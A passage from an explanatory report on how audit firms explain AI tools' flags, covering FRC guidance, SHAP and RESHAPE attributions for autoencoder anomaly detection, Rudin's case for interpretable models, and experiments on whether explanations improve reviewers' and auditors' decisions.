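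The firm relies heavily on testing before release instead. It tests each prompt separately and the whole tool on contracts that vary in sector, terminology and number of risk indicators. Auditors cannot write their own prompts, so the firm tests the same prompts they will use. Since nobody corrects individual classifications later, the FRC considers performance in these tests a good proxy for performance on real audits. That is reasonable if the client's contracts resemble the test contracts, but if they don't, the tool could do much worse without anyone noticing.

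A low threshold can give some protection against the LLM's mistakes. With a threshold of 4, the £480,000 contract would still be selected if the model missed the refund right and the score fell to 5, but the auditors would have more contracts to test. Referring doubtful passages to a person helps with difficult judgements, but not with clauses the model has missed.

In the FRC's other example in the March guidance, an LLM summarises a company's board minutes and cites the passage behind each part of the summary, but the auditor must still read the minutes. The firm thought a more complex system might make this unnecessary, but doubted that current models could consistently produce the quality needed.

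Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology, explained the trade-off at an event held by DataSnipper, an audit software company. According to DataSnipper's *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, he said that a firm can tolerate more errors when testing a tool if its teams review the output very thoroughly, "and vice versa". The contract tool should therefore have to meet a stricter standard in testing than the minutes tool. The FRC does not set a maximum error rate for either tool. It identifies overestimating the contract tool's effectiveness as the main risk in the firm's methodology.

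CCAB's case study on the audit manager who could not explain the flags is stricter, recommending that experienced auditors approve all AI-generated risk assessments before anyone acts on them. The FRC's hypothetical firm would not comply if this means approving each contract's classification, but the two positions are close if an auditor may approve the output as a whole.

The audit file for the contract tool includes the selected contracts, their risk indicators and the testing that followed. The FRC's list does not include the indicator results for unselected contracts. Someone who later suspected that the tool had missed refund clauses would need those results, so it would be sensible for the firm to keep them.

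### Whether an approximate reason is good enough

An approximate explanation can mislead an auditor. Suppose the unusual pair of accounts contributed most to the £480,000 entry's score, but the explanation method identifies the posting time as the main factor. The team might spend its first day finding out who was in the office on New Year's Eve. It would still have to establish whether the sale was real, so the mistake would probably delay the team without changing its conclusion.

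The risk is greater when auditors use the explanation to judge the tool. The FRC's journal methodology requires them to understand why it was reasonable for the model to flag an entry. A plausible but wrong explanation could satisfy that requirement and hide a real fault. In the episode with the wrong descriptions, the team also relied on the tool giving an accurate reason for its flags. If the tool had attributed them to the person who posted the entries, the team might never have compared the entries with the other "card fees".

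The FRC's approach is therefore convincing when an explanation only guides the testing of an entry that auditors will test anyway. When an explanation is part of the case for trusting the tool, or for not testing other entries, the firm needs evidence that the explanation is accurate. The FRC expects a central record of how the firm made the tool explainable, but its documentation list has no specific item for testing the explanations. A firm could check an explanation that cites the posting time by changing that time in a copy of the ledger and running the tool again. If the score hardly changes, the posting time was probably not the main reason for the flag.

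The March guidance raises a similar issue with LLMs. The FRC suggests that an output could include the model's chain of thought, with references to the information considered, to help auditors interpret it correctly. The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. For the variable price in the worked example, the model might write that the final price depends on the customer's spring sales and cite the clause. Checking that clause is safer than trusting the model's account of its reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the 0.6 rating.

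Professional bodies have mostly welcomed the guidance, and their criticisms concern other matters. ICAEW's 2025 article lists a "sophisticated view on appropriate explainability" among the June guidance's key features, but the phrase comes from the FRC's own press release. In the same article, Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, calls the guidance a positive first step and asks for more practical examples.

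ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) is more critical of the March document. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, says an auditor who uses the contract tool cannot assume the contract checking is done. He was disappointed to find automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, "buried in just a single paragraph". The FRC mentions it in several other places, but always briefly. Clark also wanted advice on dealing with software vendors, and Pay noted that smaller firms lack the specialist teams the guidance assumes.

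None of these comments addresses how accurate a post hoc explanation needs to be. CCAB comes a little closer in its draft *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), where it expects accountants to be able to explain any material limitations of a tool or its outputs to the client. An audit manager who tells a finance chief that the posting time caused a flag should therefore add that this is an estimate, if it is.

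It is not yet clear how far real firms follow the FRC's examples. At the time of the 2024 review, the six largest firms were using generative AI for tools such as chatbots, not for audit procedures. McConnon said at the DataSnipper event that the FRC planned to review, later in 2026, how eight leading UK firms use generative AI, and to share what it finds.

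## Attributing a neural network's flag to parts of an entry

The FRC's hypothetical audit firm would use a method such as SHAP or LIME to show auditors which features of an entry led its neural network to flag it. *RESHAPE* (Müller, Schreyer and colleagues, 2022) adapts SHAP to do this for journal entries. For the £480,000 entry, the method might produce a short table with the late hour and the revenue account at the top. How far an auditor can rely on that table depends on how the network calculates the entry's score and how the method divides that score among the features.

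### How an autoencoder scores an entry

The network is an autoencoder, the same kind that Schreyer and colleagues trained to compress and rebuild ledger entries. It works in five steps:

1. **Encode.** A network processes only numbers, so the software gives every possible value of a text field its own column. An entry to the revenue account has a 1 in the revenue column and a 0 in the column for every other account. In one of the ledgers used to test RESHAPE, nine fields became 704 columns.
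2. **Compress.** A series of ever narrower layers reduces the 704 numbers to three.
3. **Reconstruct.** A mirror-image series of layers expands the three numbers back to 704.
4. **Measure.** The software compares each reconstructed column with the original and adds up the differences. The total is the reconstruction error, which serves as the anomaly score.
5. **Flag.** Any entry whose error exceeds a threshold goes to the auditor.

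Training adjusts the network to keep these errors small across the whole ledger. Three numbers cannot hold every detail of every entry, so the network has to rely on patterns that many entries share. It therefore makes larger errors on entries that break those patterns.

One field can cause a reconstruction error in another. If staff normally credit revenue during the day, the network may reconstruct the £480,000 entry with a daytime hour because the entry credits a revenue account. The error then appears in the hour field.

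*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a prescription for a large quantity of painkillers. The network reconstructs a much smaller quantity because the patient is 30, has no illnesses and received another prescription five days earlier. A list of badly reconstructed fields would show only that the quantity was odd, so Antwarg and colleagues used SHAP to identify which other fields had lowered the reconstructed quantity.

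### How Shapley values divide a score

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in the 1950s for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It treats the features of an entry as the players and the model's output as the payoff. LIME, the other common method, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one entry and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

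The Shapley value of feature *j* is:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq K \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

*K* is the set of all features, and *S* is any group of features that leaves out *j*. *v(S)* is the score when only the features in *S* have their real values. The bracket on the right is the change in the score when *j* joins *S*. The fraction weights each change so that the result is an average over every order in which the features could join.

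Suppose a tool scores manual entries on just two features, the hour and the account. A network cannot leave a field blank, so SHAP replaces a missing value with values from other entries, called the background set, and averages the resulting scores. These invented scores are for the £480,000 entry:

| Features with their real values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Late hour only | 0.2 |
| Revenue account only | 0.3 |
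| Both | 0.9 |

With two features there are two possible orders, so each change has a weight of ½:

- Late hour: ½ × (0.2 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = **0.35**
- Revenue account: ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.2) = **0.45**

The shares add up to 0.8, the whole difference between the entry's score of 0.9 and the starting score of 0.1. This is useful because it leaves no part of the score unexplained.

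But an auditor who sees only the shares, 0.35 and 0.45, cannot tell that the combination of the two features accounted for most of the score. The late hour alone adds 0.1 and the revenue account alone adds 0.2. If these were the only effects, the entry would score 0.4. The other 0.5 comes from the combination, and the Shapley rule gives half of it to each feature.

A different entry could have the same shares. If the late hour alone scored 0.45 and the revenue account alone scored 0.55, with 0.1 for neither and 0.9 for both, the shares would again be 0.35 and 0.45. Each feature would then be unusual on its own, and the combination would add nothing beyond their separate effects. The first entry is a local anomaly, the kind that Schreyer and colleagues considered the greater fraud risk, and the second is a global one.

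An auditor could tell the two entries apart by changing the hour to noon and rerunning the tool. The first entry's score would fall from 0.9 to 0.3, and the second's only to 0.55. The tool could also print all four scores next to the shares, but this soon becomes impractical because each extra feature doubles the number of groups. Nine features produce 512 groups and 25 produce more than 33 million, so in practice SHAP estimates the shares from a sample.

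### From hundreds of columns to one figure per field

SHAP explains one number at a time, but an autoencoder produces a whole row of them. Before RESHAPE, researchers had tried two ways to handle this. LossSHAP explains the total error of the entry, which Müller and colleagues consider too coarse for an auditor. Antwarg and colleagues' method explains each reconstructed number separately, so in a ledger with 704 columns, an auditor could get one explanation for the column "account is revenue" and another for "account is cash".

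RESHAPE explains the error of each field:

1. It adds up the errors in all the columns that belong to the same field, ranks the fields by this total and keeps the worst few.
2. For each of those fields, it runs SHAP with the field's error as the payoff. This gives one figure for every field of the entry.
3. It separates the fields that increased the error from those that reduced it, and shows the auditor the largest of each.

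For the £480,000 entry, the hour might have the largest error. The revenue account might have increased that error, while the date might have reduced it because staff often work late on 31 December. Fields that reduce an error can be as helpful as those that increase it. In the painkiller example, a recent car accident made the large quantity look less strange, and may also be why the prescription was legitimate.

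Müller and colleagues tested RESHAPE on three datasets:

- 2.09 million artificial records of true-or-false values, some of which followed logical rules, with 75,000 planted anomalies
- an artificial ledger of 533,091 entries, with 280 planted anomalies
- 238,894 real payments by the city of Philadelphia, with 300 planted anomalies.

They compared it with LossSHAP, Antwarg and colleagues' method and a random ordering of the fields. The table shows two of the measures. The first is higher when the field with the planted value is nearer the top of the explanation, and the second is lower when an irrelevant field is further down.

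| Method | Planted field: ledger | Planted field: payments | Irrelevant field: ledger | Irrelevant field: payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4.11 | 5.15 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| LossSHAP | 5.25 | 6.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Antwarg and colleagues | 2.94 | 3.41 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RESHAPE | 6.61 | 7.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

RESHAPE did best on the first measure, which is part of what Müller and colleagues call fidelity and is close to faithfulness, but on the payments its lead over LossSHAP was smaller than the variation between anomalies. LossSHAP did slightly better on the second measure, robustness. To test stability, the researchers repeated each explanation three times with different random settings, and RESHAPE's top-ranked field moved least.

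Antwarg and colleagues' method did worse than random on the planted fields because it looks for the other fields that led the network to its reconstruction. Each anomaly in this test had one random value that appeared nowhere else in the data, so the other fields had nothing to do with it. On the artificial logical rules, where a value was wrong because it didn't fit two others, the same method almost always put one of those two others first. RESHAPE more often put the wrong value first. Both answers are reasonable. When an entry's hour is odd for its account, RESHAPE tends to point to the hour, and Antwarg and colleagues' method tends to point to the account.

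The results on financial data are also easier to achieve than they look. A posting key that no other entry uses is an extreme global anomaly, which a simple rule could find and explain exactly. Müller and colleagues tested explanations of broken combinations only on the true-or-false records, so the evidence is weakest for the flags that auditors most need explained. No auditors took part in the tests.

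### Explaining a simpler copy of the network

Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick (2022), in *XAI in the Audit Domain*, avoided explaining the autoencoder directly. They used 6,643 entries from the domestic revenue account of a food company. An autoencoder labelled each entry as regular or suspicious, and the researchers then trained three other models to predict the labels:

- a decision tree, which sorts entries by a series of yes-or-no tests
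- a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature
- a second neural network, which they explained with SHAP.

They assumed that these models would rely on the same features as the autoencoder, and their explanations describe what the suspicious entries have in common. An auditor could use those explanations to judge whether the tool makes sense for a revenue account. RESHAPE is better suited to defending a single flag because it starts from the autoencoder's errors on that entry, which are lost when the result is reduced to a yes-or-no label.

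The top-ranked field was different for each of the three models. The decision tree relied most on whether a line was a debit or a credit, and the logistic regression gave the largest weight to the amount. The posting key, a code for the type of posting, was irrelevant to the decision tree but ranked near the top for the other two models.

The posting key probably added no information once the tree had used the debit marker. In SAP, the software this company used, the key determines whether a line is a debit or a credit. The logistic regression gave exactly the same weight to the debit marker and to one of the keys, which suggests that they carried the same information. Each ranking can accurately describe its own model, but this doesn't establish which of them, if any, does so for the autoencoder.

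Nine auditors then compared the rankings with their own. They gave an average of 3 out of 7 to the statement that the rankings matched their expectations, though they also said they had gained new insights. Technical fields such as the posting key ranked higher than they expected, which they attributed to people finding it hard to see patterns in those fields. An explanation can still be correct when it doesn't match auditors' expectations, and one that always matched might only confirm what they already believed.

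### What the shares depend on

The first Shapley calculation used a background set drawn from the whole year. Suppose the set instead contains only year-end entries, all of which staff posted late. SHAP would then replace the hour of the £480,000 entry with another late hour, so the replacement would make no difference.

| | Whole year | Year-end entries only |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.2 |
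| Late hour only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Revenue account only | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Share of the late hour** | **0.35** | **0** |
| **Share of the revenue account** | **0.45** | **0.7** |

The hour's share is now ½ × (0.2 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0. The account's share is ½ × (0.9 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.7.

Both explanations are correct, and the entry, the network and the final score are the same in both. The late hour distinguishes the entry from a typical one in March, but not from the others made at the year end. The score would still fall to 0.3 if someone posted the same entry at noon, so the 0 does not mean that the tool ignored the hour.

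A poor background set can also produce a wrong explanation. Antwarg and colleagues built a simple network by hand so they would know the right explanation for each of 5,000 anomalies. SHAP left out a feature in seven cases, and a larger background set fixed all seven. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) cites earlier work in which explanations varied because the software chose the background data at random. Müller and colleagues used 500 background entries for a ledger of more than half a million. An evidence trail that includes SHAP shares should therefore identify the background set, or a second auditor may get different shares for the same flag.

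A model's training data determines what it treats as normal. ACCA (2020) gives a simplified example of a model trained on transactions by full-time office staff. When the organisation extended the trial to everyone, the model flagged large numbers of legitimate transactions by shift workers because of their time stamps. Explanations would have helped someone notice that time stamps kept appearing among the reasons for the flags. The remedy was to compare the time of each transaction with the worker's contracted hours, which changes the model's data rather than the explanation method.

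Related fields cause a different problem. Suppose a ledger contains both the posting hour and a marker for "outside office hours", and either one is enough to raise the score from 0.1 to 0.5. SHAP gives each a share of ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0 = 0.2. A third field with a share of 0.3 would rank above both, although the two fields together contributed 0.4. SHAP can also create impossible entries when it replaces only one of two related fields, such as a credit line with a posting key for debits. The network's scores for these entries then become part of the explanation.

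*Challenges for Leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Audit Procedures* (Gu, Duan and Vasarhelyi, 2025) lists six obstacles to using these methods in audits: the limits of feature importance, dependence on how people prepare the data, the difficulty of verifying explanations, variation between techniques, auditors' attitudes and computing time. As an example of dependence on data preparation, Gnoss and colleagues added a marker for postings close to the year end, and without it none of their explanations could have included closeness to the year end as a feature. Verification may be the hardest of the six to overcome, because a real ledger has no list of correct explanations to compare with.

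Some of the clues auditors look for span several entries. If someone reverses the £480,000 entry on 3 January, that is good reason for suspicion, but a tool that scores each entry separately cannot use the reversal to explain its flag. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (Na, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with money laundering. A large cryptocurrency transfer may be suspicious only because it belongs to a chain of transfers that disperses the money. If the tool attributes a high share of the score to the amount, that could equally fit a theft, a step in a laundering scheme or a legitimate transfer by a wealthy customer.

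SHAP can assign a share of the model's output to any input feature, including "reversed within a week" if someone adds it, so their conclusion that SHAP is fundamentally unable to represent such relationships goes too far. *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025) describes how some newer detectors represent journal entries as graphs of connected items. An explanation of their flags would need to name the connections as well as the fields.

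Na and colleagues prefer an explanation that follows a path from a broad type of anomaly down to specific keywords. A panel of 24 professionals rated it more highly than a list of features. However, a language model assigns the categories, and the system chooses the path that best matches the transaction and related news. The path is a readable interpretation of the transaction and may not show what raised the score.

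### Turning an unusual value into something to check

Even a faithful attribution is written in the model's terms. An auditor can't tell from "Revenue account, 0.45" what might be wrong with the revenue or which document to ask for. Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation*, tried to supply this information using remarks from past audits. Instead of journal entries, they collected 11,460 annual financial statements from 2,292 listed Indian companies, along with the audit reports.

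Their system flags statements with unusual figures and names those figures. For one company, these included short-term provisions, which are amounts set aside for expected costs. The system matches each figure to a term in XBRL, a standard vocabulary for financial reports, and looks for critical remarks about the same term in past audit reports. For example, it found a remark that a company had made no provision for pending sales tax. The researchers turned this into the suggestion "Check if provisions for pending taxes have been made."

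This improves on a list of shares because it gives the auditor a possible explanation to test. A similar system for journal entries might connect the £480,000 entry with past remarks about sales recorded before delivery, and suggest checking the delivery date. But those remarks would be about other companies' accounts, so they could not show that this company had done the same thing. The system would also be no help with a type of fraud that earlier auditors had never noticed.

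Jadhav and colleagues also measured whether explanation methods identified the right figures. There was no list of the wrong figures, so they made a substitute from each company's audit report. Two language models picked out critical sentences, and a matching procedure linked these to figures in the accounts. The researchers call the results "silver" labels and warn that a label doesn't prove misinformation. The matching also loses detail. For example, a remark about unpaid sales tax became a label for total current liabilities because the dataset had no separate figure for sales tax.

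They took 20 companies that one of their models had flagged and reported results for seven. SHAP and LIME each had an average F1 of 0.11. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method names most of the right figures and few wrong ones. The best of the five methods, which isolates unusual companies by repeatedly splitting the data at random, reached 0.24. Some of the other 13 companies had no usable labels. The rest were left out because no method named a correct figure, so the averages exclude these complete failures.

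The low scores are weak evidence about whether SHAP is faithful. SHAP and LIME explained a separate model trained on the silver labels, not the one that had flagged the companies. The test also compared their explanations with what auditors had criticised. If a model flagged a company for something the auditors had not criticised, SHAP would have scored 0 even if it reported that reason perfectly. Such an explanation may be no use to an auditor, even though it is accurate. An inaccurate explanation could also match an auditor's concern by luck.

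*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) blurs the distinction between flags and findings when it concludes that SHAP explanations turn a model's outputs into "actionable audit findings". The outputs may be actionable, but they are only flags until someone has tested the transactions. The paper leaves work on real banking data for the future.

### Whether to use a simpler model instead

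Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use models they can understand from the start, because explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practices. In slides for a 2021 talk, Rudin defines a black box as a formula that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary. By this definition, even a simple table of risk weights is a black box if the software vendor keeps it secret.

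The first of her two main arguments is about faithfulness. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because its calculation is the explanation. One of her examples is Glenn Rodriguez, who lost a chance of parole because of a miscalculated score from a risk tool called COMPAS. If the formula is visible, someone can find such a mistake by redoing the calculation.

The second is accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. In a 2020 talk, she said that interpretable models do not seem less accurate for high-stakes decisions, and that people who understand a model can find its faults and improve it.

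For a ledger, an interpretable detector could count how often each pair of accounts appears together. It could then give an exact reason for a flag, such as "This pair appeared in 2 of last year's 40,000 entries", which an auditor can check in a spreadsheet.

People usually reply that some patterns are too complicated for a model like this. Nine fields can form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, and each group has many possible combinations of values. Most combinations are rare, so a tool that flagged every rare one would give the auditor too many harmless entries to review. An autoencoder can learn which rare combinations still fit the general pattern. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* similarly argues that simple models cannot adequately represent many interesting problems in science and medicine.

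Interpretable models can be hard to understand too. *No silver bullet* points out that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and argues that such models also need explaining. A decision tree is easy to follow with five tests but may not be with five hundred. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-off as still contentious, partly because researchers have no objective measure of interpretability.

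*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An opaque model reached 0.917 and an interpretable one 0.900. A predictor built only from SHAP's explanations of the opaque model reached 0.895, so it predicted almost as well as the interpretable model. Relationships between features, at the levels typical of tabular data, reduced the quality of the explanations only slightly. The paper acknowledges the objection that an unfaithful explanation could still predict well for the wrong reasons.

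*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested faithfulness more directly. It applied SHAP and LIME to an interpretable health model whose correct feature ranking was already known. SHAP's ranking scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, where 1 means perfect agreement. LIME scored about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples and missed roughly half of the ten most important features. SHAP therefore estimated the ranking reasonably well when given enough computing time, although the exact ranking was available from the model itself.

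Rudin's argument about faithfulness applies to audits without much change. Her argument about accuracy is harder to apply, because it depends on comparing models on cases with known outcomes, and an auditor rarely knows which entries in a ledger are fraudulent. A firm can plant anomalies, but the results depend on which kinds it plants. Neither of the two recent experiments used ledgers, so they cannot show how much accuracy an audit firm would lose by using a simpler tool.

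If the decision tree that Gnoss and colleagues trained agrees with the autoencoder on nearly every entry, the firm could use the tree to flag entries and give exact reasons. If they often disagree, the tree does not reliably explain the autoencoder's flags. Either way, the firm would have to check the agreement on new ledgers, because the tree learned from one revenue account at one company.

A firm could run an interpretable detector first and use the network to look for what the detector missed. If the interpretable detector flags the £480,000 entry because its pair of accounts is rare, the auditor has an exact reason to investigate and doesn't need a SHAP estimate to justify the work. The firm would then need post hoc explanations mainly for entries that only the network flagged.

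## Whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions

A feature attribution can describe a model accurately without helping the person who reads it. Researchers test this by giving people similar cases with and without explanations and comparing their decisions. Much of the evidence closest to auditing comes from fraud detection, where analysts also review cases a model has flagged.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley explanation with no explanation, using 3,735 case reviews from 37 people. XAI stands for explainable AI. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

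### Eight explanations and a control

The cases came from five datasets. One contained card payments from a real fraud-detection system, and the others were public benchmarks on loan applicants, home-equity credit, income and health risks in pregnancy. For each case, participants chose "risk" or "no risk".

The screen showed the model's risk score and how it compared with other cases' scores. Below that, a bar chart showed the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short sentences described them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the case's raw data. After deciding, they rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and the explanation as clear or confusing.

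In this within-subjects study, the same people worked with and without explanations, so a difference between the conditions is unlikely to arise just because one group had better reviewers. The order was random, and participants did not know which version they were seeing. The researchers adjusted for case difficulty, each person's experience, and how many cases the person had already reviewed, since people get faster with practice.

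The eight versions looked the same on screen. They differed only in the values that replaced a missing feature during the Shapley calculation.

### What the odds ratios show

The researchers reported most results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If reviewers without an explanation feel strongly confident about 40 cases in 100, the odds of strong confidence are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.58 multiplies this to 1.05, or about 51 cases in 100.

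In the table, the accuracy and confidence ratios compare each version with no explanation. The clarity ratios compare it with the average explanation.

| What replaces a missing feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from real cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
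| Values from real cases, each drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the model's verdict | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with a chosen model output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. Three versions raised confidence substantially, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. Participants found a different version clearest.

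The accuracy figures are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. For the version of the explanation with the highest ratio, 1.19, the standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers without an explanation get 80 cases in 100 right, reviewers with this version might get anywhere from 77 to 87 right.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the extra confidence as a serious risk of automation bias. It is a warning sign, but it does not show that reviewers accepted more wrong outputs, since they may have been too hesitant before. Reviewers were much less likely to be right when the model's score was badly wrong. They may have followed the wrong scores, or the same cases may have been hard for both the reviewers and the model.

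Misplaced confidence could do more harm in an audit than in the experiment. An auditor who feels sure about the £480,000 entry after reading a SHAP table may not ask for the delivery note. The experiment could not measure this effect, because its reviewers had no further documents to request.

### Why better scores did not mean clearer explanations

Developers often judge explanations by technical measures that don't need human reviewers. One test of faithfulness removes features from a case in the order the explanation ranks them. If the model quickly becomes uncertain, the explanation ranked important features first. Other measures check whether the explanation stays stable when the case changes slightly, or how much it concentrates on a few features.

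None of these measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. The version that replaced missing features with zero did best on the removal test, but participants rated it the most confusing. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although developers usually assume shorter explanations are easier to use.

The study didn't test the reasons for this, but one is fairly clear. The technical measures compare the explanation with the model, while a reviewer tries to connect it with the case. With a background of zeros, SHAP would replace the posting hour of the £480,000 entry with midnight, which is also a late hour. As with the year-end background set, the posting time would therefore get almost no share of the score. That may be faithful to the model, but it would puzzle an auditor who has just noticed that someone posted the entry at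 23:47.

The screen may also explain part of the result on concentration. It showed four bars for every version, so reviewers had just as much to read when an explanation put nearly all the weight on two features.

These measures are still useful for checking an explanation against its model, but a firm can't assume from a good score that its auditors will understand the explanation or make better decisions with it.

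The study's main weakness as evidence about auditors is its participants. Only five of the 37 were professional fraud analysts. Two-thirds already knew about Shapley explanations, and most had no special knowledge of the subject of the cases. The study also took place under controlled conditions, so it can't tell us how people's habits would change over months of use. Feedzai has a commercial interest in the subject, but the finding that explanations did not improve accuracy does little to serve that interest. The researchers have also published the review data so that others can check it.

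### A result that changed in a realistic setting

Two earlier experiments involving Feedzai used only professional analysts, but just three of them. The analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's model to classify.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, showed analysts the payment data alone, then added the model's score for a new set of payments, and finally added explanations. Accuracy was 62% with the data alone, 51% with the score added, and between 57% and 60% with explanations. The score appeared to mislead the analysts and the explanations appeared to partly offset this, but the improvement from explanations was not statistically significant.

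Half the payments in this experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those sent for review in practice, so analysts who relied on their experience would have expected far less fraud than there was. The analysts also had to approve or reject every payment, although in their normal work they could pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts but restored the real fraud rate and the option to refer a payment. They also used 500 payments in each condition, up from 200 or 300.

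Accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time. So the researchers also calculated the share of possible revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value, and a wrongly rejected customer as a loss of 0.8 times the value.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
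|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features as the explanation | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |

In the realistic setting, the score raised accuracy and made the analysts much faster. Adding explanations slowed them down without improving accuracy or reducing the loss. TreeInterpreter is another attribution method, designed for models built from decision trees.

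The random explanations, which named features that the software had picked by chance, are a particularly good check. The analysts rated this information as much worse than the real explanations and felt less confident, but they did about as well with it.

Analysts' confidence rose again when they were given explanations. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and between 27% and 36% with explanations. However, they did not refer fewer payments to senior colleagues than they had with the score alone, so the added confidence may not have affected what they did.

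The second experiment is more convincing, but it had only three analysts, who all went through every condition in the same order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the random and irrelevant ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations as they went, which would make SHAP look slow compared with the later ones.

### Results across many studies

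In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), Felix Haag of the University of Bamberg combined results from 33 experiments on explanations in many kinds of task. The analysis excluded within-subjects studies, so it does not draw on the Feedzai experiments.

People who received AI advice with explanations did moderately better than people with no AI help, by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how much results typically vary from person to person). But most of the benefit came from the advice itself. In a comparison covering 7,706 participants, people who received both advice and explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received advice alone. If reviewers' accuracy typically varies by ten percentage points, that is a gain of less than one point.

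Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Studies with a higher risk of bias, for example because they did not describe how they assigned people to groups, tended to report larger effects. Without the studies in the highest risk category, the gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The kind of explanation made no clear difference.

Explanations can help much more in some tasks than they do on average. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that experts made better decisions in real job tasks when heatmaps marked the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's prediction. An expert can look at the marked area and judge what is there, but an auditor cannot do this with a field in a ledger row.

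Haag's analysis covers only choices between fixed options and measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether an explanation would help an auditor choose which document to request.

### When auditors discount evidence from AI

Experiments with auditors mostly measure how much weight they give a tool's evidence. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted an estimate by a client's managers. Some auditors learned that the evidence came from a human specialist at their firm, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. Those with the AI evidence proposed smaller corrections, particularly when the managers had based their estimate on relatively objective inputs. This is an example of algorithm aversion, which Commerford and colleagues define as discounting a computer's advice more than identical advice from a person.

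This kind of discounting favours the client. If the firm's system correctly flags profit as too high, an auditor who gives that result too little weight will leave part of the error uncorrected.

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested whether a more specific explanation would help. They asked 98 audit managers to review a fictional insurer's reserve for future claims. The insurer had set aside $560 million, while the audit firm's specialist, either a human or an AI system, estimated $588 million. The insurer and the specialist disagreed mainly about how much people would travel after the pandemic, which matters because more travel leads to more car accidents.

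Every manager received a brief outline of the specialist's method and assumptions. Half also received a section on the specific factors behind the travel forecast. The managers then proposed an increase in the reserve, and a larger increase meant that they had relied more on the specialist. These are the averages:

| Source of the estimate | Brief explanation | Specific explanation |
|---|---|---|
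| Human specialist | $19.2 million | $15.7 million |
| AI system | $12.8 million | $16.7 million |

Managers relied more on the human than on the system when the explanation was brief, but there was no significant difference when it was specific. Commerford and Holman conclude that managers given little detail judged the estimate by its source, while those given more detail judged the evidence.

The separate changes behind this pattern are less certain. The increase for the AI system, from $12.8 million to $16.7 million, was only marginally significant, and the decrease for the human specialist was not significant. The experiment also had no correct answer, since nobody knew how much people would travel. The results show that explanations may change how much auditors rely on a system, but not whether their decisions improve as a result.

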